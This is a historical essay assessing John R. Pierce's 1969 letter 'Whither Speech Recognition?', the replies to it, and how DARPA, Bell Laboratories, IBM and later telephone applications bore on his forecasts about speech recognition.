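# John R. Pierce's 1969 letter "Whither Speech Recognition?" and how its forecast turned out

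## Pierce and the argument of his 1969 letter

Speech recognition is the conversion of spoken words into text or commands by machine. Engineers had worked on it for about 25 years when John R. Pierce published a three-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in October 1969. Pierce was a research executive at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone system. He thought the field's grand aim impossible without something close to human intelligence, its modest products useless, and most of its practitioners poor scientists. A rebuttal was in draft by the end of November. Later writers have blamed the letter for halting speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories and for a wider loss of research money. Whether Pierce was wrong depends on the claim, because he made claims of quite different kinds, and the fact that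 people now dictate messages to their phones does not settle them all.

### Pierce and ALPAC

Pierce was already an accomplished engineer when he wrote the letter. In *John Robinson Pierce*, a biographical memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, David, Mathews and Noll call him the father of communications satellites, referring to Echo (1960) and Telstar (1962), and credit him with coining the word "transistor". He joined Bell Laboratories in 1936 and worked on vacuum tubes, including tubes for wartime radar. In 1948 he published a paper with Bernard Oliver and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, on pulse code modulation, which sends speech and other signals in digital form. He eventually became executive director of communications research.

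Pierce's division included speech and hearing, a subject he did not know when he was assigned it. Edward David, who shared the assignment, remembered Pierce asking him what he knew about it. David answered, "Very little," and Pierce proposed that they write a book. The book came out in 1958, so by the time of the letter Pierce had been overseeing such work for more than ten years.

Pierce did not dislike speculative research in general. He wrote science fiction under the name J. J. Coupling, and he supported his colleague Max Mathews's work on computer music programs when AT&T's administrators asked what music had to do with telephones. But he had a low opinion of artificial intelligence, which he called "mostly real stupidity". David and colleagues also quote a test from his 1961 book on information theory, which says that a new idea must have some solid and demonstrated value, however narrow,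 before it deserves notice for its breadth. Much of the 1969 letter applies that test to speech recognition.

Pierce had held machine translation to a similar standard three years earlier, as chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. According to the summary in *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022), the committee concluded in 1966 that the United States had enough human translators, and that readers took longer to read machine output and understood less of it, even after costly correction by an editor. It advised the government to support linguistics, including computational linguistics, as a science, without expecting better machine translation in return. The committee was enthusiastic about the science. It compared the challenges of the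 new linguistics with those of particle physics and noted that the tools cost far less, in a passage reprinted in *Fred Jelinek*, the linguist Mark Liberman's 2010 obituary of an IBM speech researcher. Deep cuts in American funding for machine translation followed.

### What recognizers could do before 1969

A recognizer is ordinarily a machine that recognizes speech, though Pierce often used the word for the person who builds one. The machines of the 1960s could do very little. Jelinek (2009) recalled that Ernest Nassimbene of IBM demonstrated a recognizer "in a shoe box" at the 1964 World's Fair in New York, which took spoken digits one at a time. In 1967 Science News reported on a promising device by another IBM engineer, Genung Clapper, that could recognize the words "one" through "nine". Earlier machines had cut a word into segments and measured the absolute loudness of each, but Clapper's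 allowed for the variability of human speech by comparing the loudness of a segment at a given pitch with that of its neighbours.

The Japanese speech engineer Furui (2015), in a retrospective also titled *Whither Speech Recognition?*, describes how speech recognizers of the period usually worked. A bank of analogue filters picked out formants, the resonant frequencies of the vocal tract, and logic circuits then applied rules of thumb to them. Pierce put accuracy at about 95 percent for small vocabularies and a few speakers, and somewhat higher for a single speaker. By 1969 Raj Reddy, one of the field's leading researchers, had reached 95 percent with a hundred-word vocabulary, in real time, on a PDP-10 computer.

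Expectations had been much higher. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who became an influential figure in computing, estimated that significant speech recognition would arrive by 1965, as Communications of the ACM later noted. Fry wrote in *Automatic Speech Recognition* in 1961 that work on the problem had already gone on for fifteen or twenty years. He classed much of the literature as "philosophical", meaning papers that listed the operations a recognizer would have to perform. In 1965, Nilo Lindgren still described machines that recognize natural speech as "far away" in *Machine recognition of human language*, a survey for the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*.

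Pierce wrote in his abstract that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away", as reproduced in a lecture on the website of the engineers' society IEEE (2021). The letter gave offence for reasons other than this forecast, which engineers had read in nearly the same words in their own magazine four years earlier.

### The case against the field

Pierce began by arguing that lavish funding of science after the Second World War, and even more after Sputnik, had produced some strange behaviour. He found some of the strangest in speech recognition, along with space, artificial intelligence and cybernetics. In the passages that Liberman reprints, Pierce compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for making gasoline out of water or getting gold from the sea. An offer to make soap a tenth cheaper, he argued, does not attract careless money. "To sell suckers," he wrote,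 "one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also suspected that part of the appeal lay in Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and he remarked that a program that understands nothing can fool some people some of the time.

Pierce thought researchers were fooling themselves as well as their sponsors, because the glamour blinded both equally. He had some experience of winning support himself. In *John R. Pierce*, an oral history interview at Caltech, Pierce (1979) described getting Echo launched as a matter of persuading people to spend time and money on something they could be enthusiastic about. But this part of the letter is weakly argued. He made a charge about motives and supported it with comparisons rather than figures, including a comparison with going to the moon, which American astronauts had done three months before the letter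 appeared.

Pierce's main scientific argument was that spoken English is in general "not recognizable phoneme by phoneme or word by word". A phoneme is the smallest unit of sound that distinguishes one word from another in a language, such as the first sounds of "bat" and "pat" in English. He thought people understand speech because they have a general sense of what a conversation is about and can guess the rest. This argument counted against an obvious design for a recognizer, which is to identify the phonemes in order and assemble the words from them.

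Pierce cited the psychologist William James, who had observed in *Talks To Teachers On Psychology* (1899) that memory supplies much of what listeners believe they hear. James thought that people at a play in a foreign language have less trouble understanding the actors than hearing their words. They hear just as little in a theatre at home, but their stock of English verbal associations lets them recognize words from much slighter hints. Pierce added his own example of a noisy streetcar, where a native speaker can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in the language cannot.

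It is a good example because both listeners receive the same sound and both know the language well. They differ in how deeply they know it, so hearing must depend partly on that familiarity. Furui, who entered the field in 1970 and spent his career in it, agrees. He adds that the spectrum of a phoneme shifts with the sounds on either side, which makes single phonemes hard to identify accurately, and that experiments have confirmed that listeners perceive a phoneme sooner when it is inside a word they know. Pierce's claim about human hearing is the best supported in the letter, but it is not a prediction about machines.

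### The phonetic typewriter

Pierce drew from this his best-known conclusion, which Liberman also reprints. He called a "phonetic typewriter" "simply impossible" unless the machine was about as intelligent as a native English speaker and knew the language about as well. "Phonetic typewriter" was the 1960s name for a machine that would type whatever anyone said, on any subject and with any vocabulary.

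Pierce's "unless" left open the possibility of a machine that transcribes general speech, provided it had the intelligence and knowledge he demanded. A working phonetic typewriter would therefore support his claim if it had them and count against it only if it lacked them.

Pierce's inference from James's observation to the typewriter is weaker than the observation itself. The streetcar example shows that knowing a language helps when the sound is poor, but not how much knowledge is enough, or that a machine must make up for poor sound the way a person does. James's explanation also relies only on verbal associations, the tendency of some words to call up others, which are far less than the intelligence Pierce concluded was necessary. A listener could have plenty of them and still miss the point of a conversation. Pierce also offered no measure of what would count as comparable to a native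 speaker, so two people could watch the same machine and disagree about whether it met his condition.

### Limited machines and their economic use

Pierce also asked whether anyone could make money from the machines that already worked to some extent. He doubted that people needed to talk to computers at all. Cieri and colleagues quote him comparing this to insisting that "an automobile should respond to gee", the call that turns a horse to the right, and remarking that "we do very well with keyboards, cards, tapes, and cathode-ray tubes".

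Pierce also could not see an economically sound application for 95 percent accuracy on a small vocabulary. A telephone example, which is not his, shows the difficulty. If a machine recognizes each spoken digit correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get a whole seven-digit number right with probability 0.95^7, or about 70 percent. About three calls in ten would go to the wrong number, and callers could already dial by hand. At 99.9 percent accuracy per digit, fewer than one call in a hundred would go wrong.

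So the verdict on limited recognizers depended heavily on a figure that might improve. It was hard to fault as a description of 1969, and Pierce's abstract uses the present tense: "Special-purpose speech recognition is severely limited." But according to the online reading notes *Pierce's harsh criticism*, he also expected performance to remain very limited unless the device understood what people were saying to it. This forecast covers modest machines as well as ambitious ones, and it depends on the same condition he set for the phonetic typewriter.

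### Mad inventors

Pierce's harshest language was about how people worked. He wrote that most builders of speech recognizers behave "not like scientists, but like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". The mad inventor relies on personal inspiration, while the untrustworthy engineer adopts untested rules and schemes. According to Pierce, the typical builder becomes convinced that he can solve "the problem", then puts together a complicated machine or program that hardly does anything or "flops in an obscure way". The work, which Pierce called "an experience, not an experiment", takes much money and time and produces no simple or certain knowledge.

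The obscurity of the failure matters because it leaves the next builder with nothing to start from. Someone who assembles a whole machine from a dozen untested ideas cannot tell which of them made it fail, whereas a researcher who changes one thing at a time and measures the effect learns something even from a bad result. Furui says the rule-of-thumb circuitry of the period prompted this criticism.

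These complaints are about conduct, so the later performance of speech recognizers cannot settle them. Judging whether Pierce was unfair to the laboratories of the 1960s requires looking at what they did and what they learned from it. His words "most" and "typical" also allow for exceptions.

Pierce's recommendations to researchers are less clear than his abuse of them. Liberman reads the letter as plainly implying that engineers should stop trying to solve the general problem until scientists had laid the foundations. That would fit ALPAC's preference for linguistics over translation machines. Pierce's abstract ends more mildly, by asking researchers to consider why they had chosen this work and what results they could reasonably hope for. The question carried weight because Pierce had chaired ALPAC.

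### A forecast without a date

Pierce did not commit himself to a year. Licklider had, and by the end of 1965 his forecast had clearly failed. Pierce's "far away" could mean ten years or a hundred, and his condition about a native speaker's knowledge has no deadline. The letter's claim about economic use comes closest to a prediction that commercial experience could disprove, but he did not say how long he expected it to hold.

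In the 1979 interview, Pierce said that his forecasts had usually been too optimistic, and gave digital transmission and switching in the telephone network as examples. He thought he had sometimes been too pessimistic, as with satellites. In 1954 he had worked out on paper how both a reflecting balloon and a satellite with its own amplifier might relay signals. But he did not know how electronics would fare in space, and in 1958 he and his colleague Rudolf Kompfner promoted the balloon project. The balloon, Echo, was launched in August 1960, and Telstar, which carried electronics, followed in July 1962.

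## The replies of speech researchers and the complaint about method

John McCarthy, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory at Stanford University, had a draft reply to Pierce in his computer files by 29 November 1969. The draft is unsigned, but McCarthy probably wrote it, since the file bears his initials. He had a stake in the argument because his former student Raj Reddy was building speech recognizers at Stanford, partly with money from ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* credits Reddy as the first to work on continuous speech, in which the speaker does not pause between words.

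McCarthy wrote the reply for the journal that had printed the letter, but it is unclear whether he ever sent it. The surviving draft has gaps where Pierce's job title and the full name of ALPAC should go, so it was not ready for print. It is also unclear whether the journal printed other replies in 1970, so the draft is evidence of the view at one well-placed laboratory, not of how the field as a whole responded.

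McCarthy said bluntly that he was replying more because of Pierce's standing with research funders than because of the letter's arguments. He did not respond to the charge of glamour and deceit, because Pierce had offered no support for it that anyone could rebut.

### The scientific case

Pierce had said that people did very well with keyboards. McCarthy answered that most people talk four to ten times as fast as they type, so speech had a large potential advantage. Its size depends on the typist. In his 1969 Stanford doctoral thesis, *Aspects of Speech Recognition by Computer*, which Reddy supervised, Vicens estimated that an improved version of his program could process a four-second sentence about three times faster than a trained typist could type it. Slow processing or frequent corrections would soon eliminate that advantage.

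McCarthy conceded much of Pierce's argument about the phonetic typewriter. He agreed that speakers often leave out sounds that are nominally present, and that typing their words in standard English often requires understanding them. But he argued that nobody yet knew how much spoken English a machine could transcribe from sound and syntax alone. This is a fair reply, since only experiment could show how far a machine would get with less than a native speaker's knowledge.

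The experiments took a long time to settle anything. Purves (1976), in *Computer Recognition of Speech*, tested how much a vocabulary and rules of syntax would help a program type one person's careful speech, and the result improved to 65 percent with syntax. That is a poor score for a typewriter, though one program cannot establish the limit of what syntax can do. In 1989, *Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding*, a Bell Laboratories paper, still called transcription "arguably impossible" without some ability to understand the message.

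McCarthy also thought a rough phonetic transcript might be useful to a human reader or as input to another program. Reddy had already tried to produce a readable string of phonemes from connected speech. Such a transcript differs from what Pierce had called impossible, because the reader still has to work out the English.

His best point was that when a person gives commands to a computer, the situation limits which messages make sense, and the program can use those limits as a human listener would. Vicens had built such a system, a desk calculator with a vocabulary of 46 words. The user stored numbers in registers with names like "Zulu" and "Stix" and gave commands such as "add Stix to Zulu", followed by "execute". At each step the program consulted a table of the words its grammar allowed next. It was likely to confuse "to" with "two", but this did no harm because the grammar never allowed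 both at the same place.

The calculator could benefit from context without anything like a native speaker's intelligence because Vicens had designed the language himself. He thought neither English nor the programming language Fortran was well suited to talking to machines, and he chose most of the words in his language to sound different from one another. The calculator is therefore good evidence for voice control within a small artificial language, but it provides little evidence about ordinary conversation.

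Finally, McCarthy said that research on the meaning of English was also progressing, though even more slowly than speech recognition, and that researchers could connect the two once the work on meaning was ready. This is more a promise than an argument. McCarthy also came close to accepting Pierce's condition for general speech, but denied that anyone had to wait for it to be met.

### A hundred words on a PDP-10

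McCarthy cited Reddy's figure of 95 percent accuracy on 100 words in real time, but admitted this was not good enough. He thought a machine ten times faster, a screen showing the words the program had recognized, and a few more years of improvement might make limited uses worthwhile. His example was giving commands to a time-sharing system, a computer that many people use at once.

No result in Vicens's thesis, finished seven months earlier, matches the figure. His main program learned a vocabulary by storing descriptions of each word as the user spoke it. It recognized 97 percent of a list of 70 French words from one speaker, taking two or three seconds per word. With 561 English words and short sentences, it reached about 92 percent after three rounds of training and took 16 or 17 seconds per item. The calculator took half a second to a second per word and got about 90 percent right, but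 Vicens ran no statistical test on it. He thought that real-time operation would require a computer about five times faster than the PDP-10.

Reddy may have improved the program by November. Even so, McCarthy's figure combines the accuracy of Vicens's slow program with a speed that Vicens's fast program had not quite reached. It also omits the number of speakers, which mattered a great deal. The main program did best with voices it had been trained on, and it took 9 to 12 seconds per word when ten people recorded the same list of words.

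The chance of an error grows with each word of a spoken command, as it does with each digit of a telephone number, but the display McCarthy wanted would make errors easier to correct. Vicens's calculator already showed each word on a screen as it recognized it, and the user could say "rub out" to delete a mistake. Correcting an error this way takes a few seconds, whereas a misdialled call reaches a stranger. Pierce took too little account of this difference between uses in his economic argument.

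Cost was the harder problem. Vicens called it the main disadvantage of speech recognition, because recognizing the commands of time-sharing users would itself take a large computer. He could imagine a speech input station someday selling for $50,000, which was a high price for a device that would only save some typing. McCarthy's forecast was a reasonable guess about falling prices, but Pierce was right that nobody had a product in 1969.

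### Experiments and experiences

McCarthy flatly denied Pierce's charge that most builders of recognizers behaved like mad inventors. He thought that most of them were seriously learning about speech, and that their work was also teaching them how to write programs that perform well in very complex circumstances. He had not conducted a survey, as he admitted, and neither had Pierce.

But McCarthy conceded that the results of the experiments were often obscure and that the experimenter was often to blame. Computer science was new as an experimental field and had no settled standard for a good experiment. Much as Pierce had, he urged researchers to plan their work so that they would learn more than whether a method had worked.

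Vicens's thesis supports both men. He ran his program on the recordings that a rival group, Daniel Bobrow and Dennis Klatt, had used to test their own recognizer. It did slightly better than theirs on a vocabulary of clearly different words and much better when many of the words were easy to confuse. He also switched off parts of his program to see what they contributed. Performance fell by about 5 percent without a step that corrected the matching of vowels, and by about as much without a second search for words that the first had failed to identify. These are proper experiments, and their results are of some use to anyone building another recognizer.

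Fair comparisons between speech recognizers were rare. Vicens could not compare his system's speed with that of Bobrow and Klatt's because he had no timings for theirs. Ben Gold's recognizer had reached about the same accuracy as his, but Gold had used data from all the other speakers to recognize each one, which ruled out a fair comparison. Two other projects had worked on long sentences using only typed phonemes, and Vicens suspected that their programs would need substantial changes before they could handle real speech. Those two projects come close to Pierce's description of engineers who rely on untested schemes.

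Vicens also acknowledged that the rules of thumb in his own program interacted, which made it generally very hard, if not impossible, to tell what any one of them contributed. He had set many of its numerical thresholds by hand, in long cycles of debugging. Although he was careful and his program worked, he was still partly in the position Pierce had described, because he could not explain much of why it worked.

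### The common task method

The later answer to this complaint was to routinely make comparisons like the one with Bobrow and Klatt. In the common task method, an organizer chooses a task and collects recordings of speech, with a correct transcript of each. Every research group receives the same portion as training data for developing its recognizer, and the organizer holds back the rest. The groups then run their recognizers on these unseen test recordings, and a program scores the output against the transcripts. The groups can compare their scores knowing that nobody had an easier vocabulary or a quieter room.

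Holding back the test recordings is essential, because a builder can adjust thresholds until a program makes no errors on a familiar set of recordings and still not know how it will do on new ones.

The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of words the machine substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "call my office before noon" and the machine types "call my off is before noon", it has substituted "off" for "office" and inserted "is". That is two errors on five words, a rate of 40 percent. A computer can score thousands of sentences this way, applying the same rule to every system.

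Researchers at IBM had compared algorithms on fixed data since the 1970s. Liberman credits Charles Wayne with bringing the idea to DARPA (formerly ARPA) when he started a new speech recognition programme there in 1986. Under Wayne, the research groups competed against each other on shared data and were scored automatically.

Parts of this system existed before him. Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, described a programme already running under a naval officer, Commander Allen Sears. The programme was preparing a shared speech database, and David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards, whom Sears put in charge of evaluating performance, presented a benchmark based on a common set of words. But Sears wanted cooperation above all, and told the groups to adopt whatever worked, whoever had invented it. Fred Jelinek of IBM, attending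 as a guest reviewer, warned them that the habit of rejecting other people's inventions was hard to break. Liberman's account adds the formal contest between groups.

Liberman argues that comparison on fixed data offered a "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof way out of Pierce's trap". He thinks DARPA at first mainly wanted to convince sceptics that the new programme would avoid both glamour and deceit. Many researchers disliked the frequent tests, which made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the method gave newcomers a well-defined task and the data to work on it. It also produced evidence of gradual progress, which could justify steady funding for decades without a hugely successful product.

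He is largely right about deceit. With scores, a sponsor does not have to trust a polished demonstration, and researchers find it harder to fool themselves. But the choice of task can still mislead a sponsor about what a score means. Good results on sentences read aloud in a quiet room do not show that a machine could follow a conversation on Pierce's streetcar. The guest reviewers in 1986 were aware of this problem and told the programme that it would need good and sufficient test data to make its systems robust. If the same test material is used repeatedly, groups can also slowly fit their systems to it.

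### Progress without explanation

Pierce also wanted knowledge, and here Liberman's case is weaker. A lower error rate shows that a change helped, but not why. Researchers have to investigate that separately, and some did. At the 1986 workshop, a group from Carnegie-Mellon University described programs that located and classified speech sounds using features visible in spectrograms, pictures of how the energy in a sound is spread across frequencies over time. The group tested the programs on new speech that people had labelled by hand, then studied pictures of the sounds the programs had got wrong. They considered the ability to understand errors a major advantage of their approach. That ability earns no credit in a contest decided by score, where a group that improves by a method it cannot explain does just as well.

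Victor Zue of MIT, whose group took part in the DARPA programme, still argued in *From Signals to Symbols to Meaning* that successful recognizers would depend on understanding how people communicate through speech and on capturing the essentials in models. By the 1990s some other speech researchers were objecting that their colleagues had mistaken steady technical improvement for a conceptual advance.

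Liberman reverses Pierce's order of science first and engineering second. He argues that more than thirty years of engineering may now permit rapid scientific progress, because scientists can use the resulting algorithms to search vast collections of speech and text for patterns. He compares these algorithms to the microscope and the telescope. This is a good argument against waiting for the science, but in 2010 he was still writing mainly about what the tools would make possible rather than what they had already revealed.

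The contests did produce narrower but sure knowledge of which methods made fewer errors on given recordings, and by how much. This was more than Pierce thought the recognizer builders of the 1960s had gained. Shared recordings also let researchers compare machines with people. In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) compared them on six collections of speech, with vocabularies from 10 words to more than 65,000, and found that machines often made over ten times as many errors as people on clear recordings of someone reading aloud. The comparison supplies a measure of performance, which Pierce's condition had lacked, but a machine might match people on it without having the knowledge of language that Pierce thought it would need.

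## Whether the letter cut off research money

Liberman makes the strongest claim about the letter's effect. He writes that Pierce's two interventions, the ALPAC report and the letter, halted most American research on machine translation and speech recognition, and that the letter had "an even more devastating effect" than the report. If one man's opinion did more damage than an official report, many laboratories must have lost funding or stopped the research because of it.

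Liberman gives no funding figures and relies instead on what people worked on. He says that in the decade or so after 1972, IBM tried to solve the general dictation problem, while most other American companies and academic researchers stayed out of the field or kept to very limited problems, such as recognizing isolated words from a small vocabulary in one familiar voice. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, written at AT&T in 1994, makes the weaker claim that Pierce succeeded in "curtailing, but not stopping" the research. The best evidence of an actual halt concerns Pierce's own laboratory.

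### Bell Laboratories

According to Furui, Pierce's judgement in the letter led Bell to stop its speech recognition research, and Fumitada Itakura, sent from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it after a gap of several years. Furui calls this well known. He worked at NTT and so had some connection with the events, but he was writing 45 years later about a decision at another company.

McCarthy's draft reply suggests that the halt at Bell came before the letter. He charged that Pierce had already killed the speech recognition work there and was really addressing the people who paid for such research elsewhere. McCarthy wrote this within two months of the letter's publication. Pierce could have ended the work in that time, but more probably he had done so earlier. If so, the letter did not cause the halt, and both came from his low opinion of the field. McCarthy was an opponent writing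 about someone else's laboratory, and he named no project and gave no date. But he was writing at the time, and he meant to publish the charge in a journal where people at Bell could easily have corrected it.

Pierce could stop speech recognition work at Bell Laboratories without writing a letter. He had run communication sciences research there since 1958, according to *Memories*, Noll's (2015) history of the laboratories. Noll, who worked in the division in the 1960s, remembers Pierce barging into his office to examine his results, and describes him as direct and precise about what he wanted done. William Baker, the vice president in charge of all research, used to get upset when people said that Bell's researchers had been free to do anything. He pointed out that managers chose and directed the areas of research in a way that let researchers believe they had much freedom. The money came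 from the telephone business, which spent about 0.3 percent of its revenue on research in the mid-1960s, so Pierce could end a project even if no outside sponsor had lost faith in it.

Other speech research at Bell continued. Rabiner's *Publication List* (2007) shows that in 1970 and 1971, around the end of Pierce's time at Bell, Rabiner and his colleagues there published papers on synthetic voices for computers and on building spoken messages from stored words. Rabiner's first paper on a recognizer, a system for identifying digits spoken by any speaker, came out in January 1975, after more than 70 publications on other subjects. Several papers on connected digits followed in 1976. The list helps to date the revival of recognition work but not the halt, because Rabiner had published nothing on recognition before the letter either.

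His colleague James Flanagan gave a similar date. In the Speech Technology interview *James L. Flanagan, Recipient of the 2005 IEEE Medal of Honor*, he said that work on recognizing speech and speakers started "around 1974", and that before then these technologies were too undeveloped to take up much research time. That would explain the date without a ban. But he must have meant only his own group's work, since Bell engineers had built Audrey, a machine that recognized spoken digits, in 1952.

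Flanagan did not mention Pierce in the award interview or in *Perspectives on the Evolution of Speech Technology* (Flanagan, 2005), a seven-minute conference talk. In the talk, he recalled that researchers had wide latitude as long as they could show that their work was relevant to the telephone business. The omission proves little, because neither was an occasion to bring up an old dispute.

Flanagan's account of Itakura largely supports Furui's, but it shows that Bell did not recruit Itakura to reverse Pierce's policy. Flanagan and his colleagues had heard Itakura give a paper in Tokyo on low bit-rate coding, which reduces the data needed to transmit speech. They were impressed, and Flanagan proposed that the two telephone companies, Bell and NTT, exchange researchers. Itakura was the first to come from NTT, and he spent two years at Bell, where he worked on a system for booking airline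 seats by voice.

Ackenhusen and Rabiner's *Microprocessor Implementation of an LPC-Based Isolated Word Recognizer* (1981) describes Bell hardware that still relied on Itakura's principle. For each word in its vocabulary, such a recognizer stores a formula that predicts the next instant of sound from the preceding ones. It applies every formula to the unknown word and chooses the one that leaves the smallest error.

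The revival at Bell may have begun a little before 1974. In November 1973, an internal note at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory listed Bell, IBM and Xerox among the companies that had entered speech understanding. The gap at Bell therefore probably lasted about four years. Pierce left for Caltech in 1971, and work resumed roughly two years later. That timing is consistent with the view that he was the obstacle, although his departure evidently did not restart the work at once.

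### ARPA's five-year programme

Less than two years after the letter appeared, a group of scientists recommended that ARPA spend five years developing machines that could understand connected speech. ARPA agreed, and the programme ran from 1971 to 1976. This is the hardest fact to reconcile with Liberman's claim.

Bill Woods, one of the researchers in ARPA's speech understanding program, described its origins at a November 1975 meeting, recorded in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). He traced it to Lawrence Roberts, then in charge of ARPA's computing research, who had an intuition that speech would enormously improve communication with computers. Experts were asked whether they could build a system in three years that would handle 10,000 words, any number of speakers and noisy input, all in real time. After a couple of days they said no, but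 thought they had a good chance with five years and more reasonable objectives.

The group, led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, reported in May 1971. It proposed a system that would accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an artificial syntax, in a quiet room with a good microphone. The system was to make fewer than 10 percent semantic errors. A semantic error is one that would make the machine do the wrong thing, so a misrecognized word does not count if the machine still interprets the request correctly.

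The group ARPA consulted was not neutral. It included Licklider, whose forecast for 1965 had failed, and Reddy, who had moved to Carnegie Mellon and would lead one of the main projects. Another member, Woods, worked for the research firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), which received one of the contracts. BBN's contract for 1974 to 1976 alone was worth $1,041,261. ARPA also paid Carnegie Mellon and the System Development Corporation to build complete systems, and supported smaller groups working on phonetics and other parts of the problem.

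Pierce may still have influenced the terms on which ARPA spent its money. KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an unsigned online history, argues that ALPAC and the letter forced ARPA to justify any new speech research defensively, and that the instructions to Newell's group reflected this scepticism. It cites no ARPA document in support, and none of the passages it quotes from the group's report names Pierce. The instructions were also ambitious, since the group was to consider a system more powerful than the isolated-word programs of Vicens and Gold.

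The group's demand for public data is better evidence. The group warned that nobody could understand claims about different systems unless researchers tested the systems on good recordings available to everyone. Such testing would have answered much of Pierce's complaint about method. But people in the field had their own reasons to want shared recordings. Vicens, for example, had been unable to compare his results fairly with Gold's.

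### What Harpy achieved

Carnegie Mellon's Harpy met the targets in September 1976. Reddy reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that it retrieved documents in response to spoken requests, using a vocabulary of 1,011 words. It got 3 percent of words wrong and had a semantic error rate of 5 percent, half the permitted rate. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in artificial intelligence research where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

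Harpy's builders combined all the sentences the program would accept, with their possible pronunciations, into a single network. To recognize speech, the program looked for the path through the network that best matched the sound. It searched efficiently by following only the best path so far and those that matched nearly as well. However, the user had to stay within a language that the builders had specified in advance.

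The conditions were easy in other ways too. KubeDojo reports that Harpy's five speakers used close-talking microphones and that each supplied 20 to 30 sentences to tune the system. Processing took about 80 times as long as the speech, so a three-second request took four minutes. The estimated cost was five dollars per sentence. Harpy still beat the speed target because the study group had assumed a far more powerful computer.

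None of the other three complete systems met the targets. For one of them, Carnegie Mellon's own Hearsay-II, errors depended heavily on the grammar. Reddy reported 16 percent semantic errors with the simple grammar that Harpy used, and 26 percent with a more complex grammar and the same vocabulary. He also acknowledged that Harpy's design needed a lot of memory and would be hard to extend to vocabularies of over 10,000 words or to more complex syntax, though he did not think the difficulty insurmountable.

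In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek recalled that the project was called a success because it "met its goals", but he considered the task too easy. By IBM's measure of difficulty, he said, ARPA's grammar left the equivalent of about two equally likely choices for each word, compared with seven in IBM's first task. His figure is doubtful because his example sentences are questions about naval ships, whereas Harpy retrieved documents, so he may have been remembering a different task. He was also a competitor. But his general objection is sound, and Reddy's account of Harpy's limits supports it. Harpy succeeded at the task ARPA had set but did little to advance the recognition of unrestricted English.

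Someone at Stanford had anticipated this in a note of November 1973, which argued that the programme had already shown that its limited goal was achievable. The note urged ARPA to move on to a much harder goal, a machine that people could address roughly as they would an eighth-grade student.

### Why ARPA stopped

ARPA did not take up that goal, and it did not extend the programme after 1976. In its statement to Congress for fiscal year 1978, DARPA listed speech understanding under "Programs Terminated", separately from the programmes it had handed over to other organizations.

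ARPA had planned a five-year programme from the start, and money was already short ten months before Harpy was demonstrated, so the programme's end was not a reaction to Harpy. According to Science Applications, Inc.'s record of the November 1975 workshop, Major Carlstrom of ARPA said that funding was reaching "a very strained point". He expected the programme to end in another year and thought ARPA would probably find it hard to keep paying at the same level. He was also deeply concerned about what would happen next, and had brought in other government agencies partly to find out what they planned to spend.

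Carlstrom said that ARPA very much wanted to keep the technology moving, and that researchers could now demonstrate things that had not been realistic before. He did not seem to have come round to Pierce's view. His remarks suggest that the funding stopped because the budget was tight and the program was scheduled to end, and nothing in them suggests that Pierce's letter, published six years earlier, played a part. DARPA was funding speech recognition again by the mid-1980s.

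### IBM and the limited recognizers

IBM expanded its speech research soon after the letter, for reasons unrelated to Pierce's argument. Jelinek says the company worried that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power. A task force studied the idea in 1971 and recommended a research group on continuous speech, which began work in early 1972. IBM already had a small speech group in Raleigh, North Carolina, and moved its three main members into the new one.

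Jelinek joined that summer, after the decision, and told the story 37 years later, so his explanation of IBM's motives is second-hand. The founding of the group is much less doubtful than the reason for it. Pierce had said that the field attracted careless money, and a company looking for ways to use up computing power perhaps did little to refute him, but he had not deterred IBM from starting the group.

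Liberman also observes that most other researchers kept to small vocabularies and isolated words. He is probably right, but the letter does not explain this well. Many recognizers of the 1960s had been just as limited. Pierce had also dismissed limited machines as uneconomic, so anyone he persuaded would have had little reason to keep building them. Yet the agenda for the 1975 workshop included an Army word recognition system and Federal Aviation Administration work on isolated words and small vocabularies. Carlstrom remarked that quite a few programmes outside ARPA had appeared in recent months.

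Pierce may have discouraged companies and students from entering the field. People who stay away from a subject leave few records, so this effect is hard to rule out or measure. It could justify the word "curtailing", but not Liberman's claim that most American research halted, because ARPA and IBM both began major projects within three years of the letter.

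## Whether later speech recognition proved Pierce wrong

Pierce failed to stop speech recognition research, and it eventually tested both of his technical claims. He had thought recognizers with tiny vocabularies would be uneconomic, but telephone companies made money from them. Dictation software came later, and whether it counts against him depends on how much knowledge of language it needed.

### Small vocabularies on the telephone

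In 1981 the Japanese telephone company NTT introduced Anser, which let bank customers ask for their balance by voice. It recognized 16 words, the ten Japanese digits and six control words. J. G. Wilpon of AT&T wrote in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* that Anser had come to serve more than 600 banks, process over 360 million calls a year and earn NTT about $30 million a year. But only about a quarter of customers chose to use speech recognition. Its accuracy was 96.5 percent, only slightly better than the 95 percent for which Pierce could see no sound application.

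Anser could succeed at that accuracy partly because its customers had few alternatives. More than 80 percent of Japanese telephones still had rotary dials in 1981. Pierce, who worked for a telephone company, had said that people did very well with keyboards, but rotary telephones have none.

AT&T's main application was automating operator-assisted calls, which it began to study in 1985. The vocabulary had five entries: four types of call, such as "collect" and "calling card", and "operator" for callers who wanted a person. Trials in 1986 and 1987 went well, but about 20 percent of callers' responses contained something besides the command, from background noise to whole sentences such as "I want to make a collect call please". Many recognizers of the time treated every sound as part of a word in the vocabulary. In 1990 AT&T developed wordspotting, which detects a key word anywhere in the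 response and ignores the rest.

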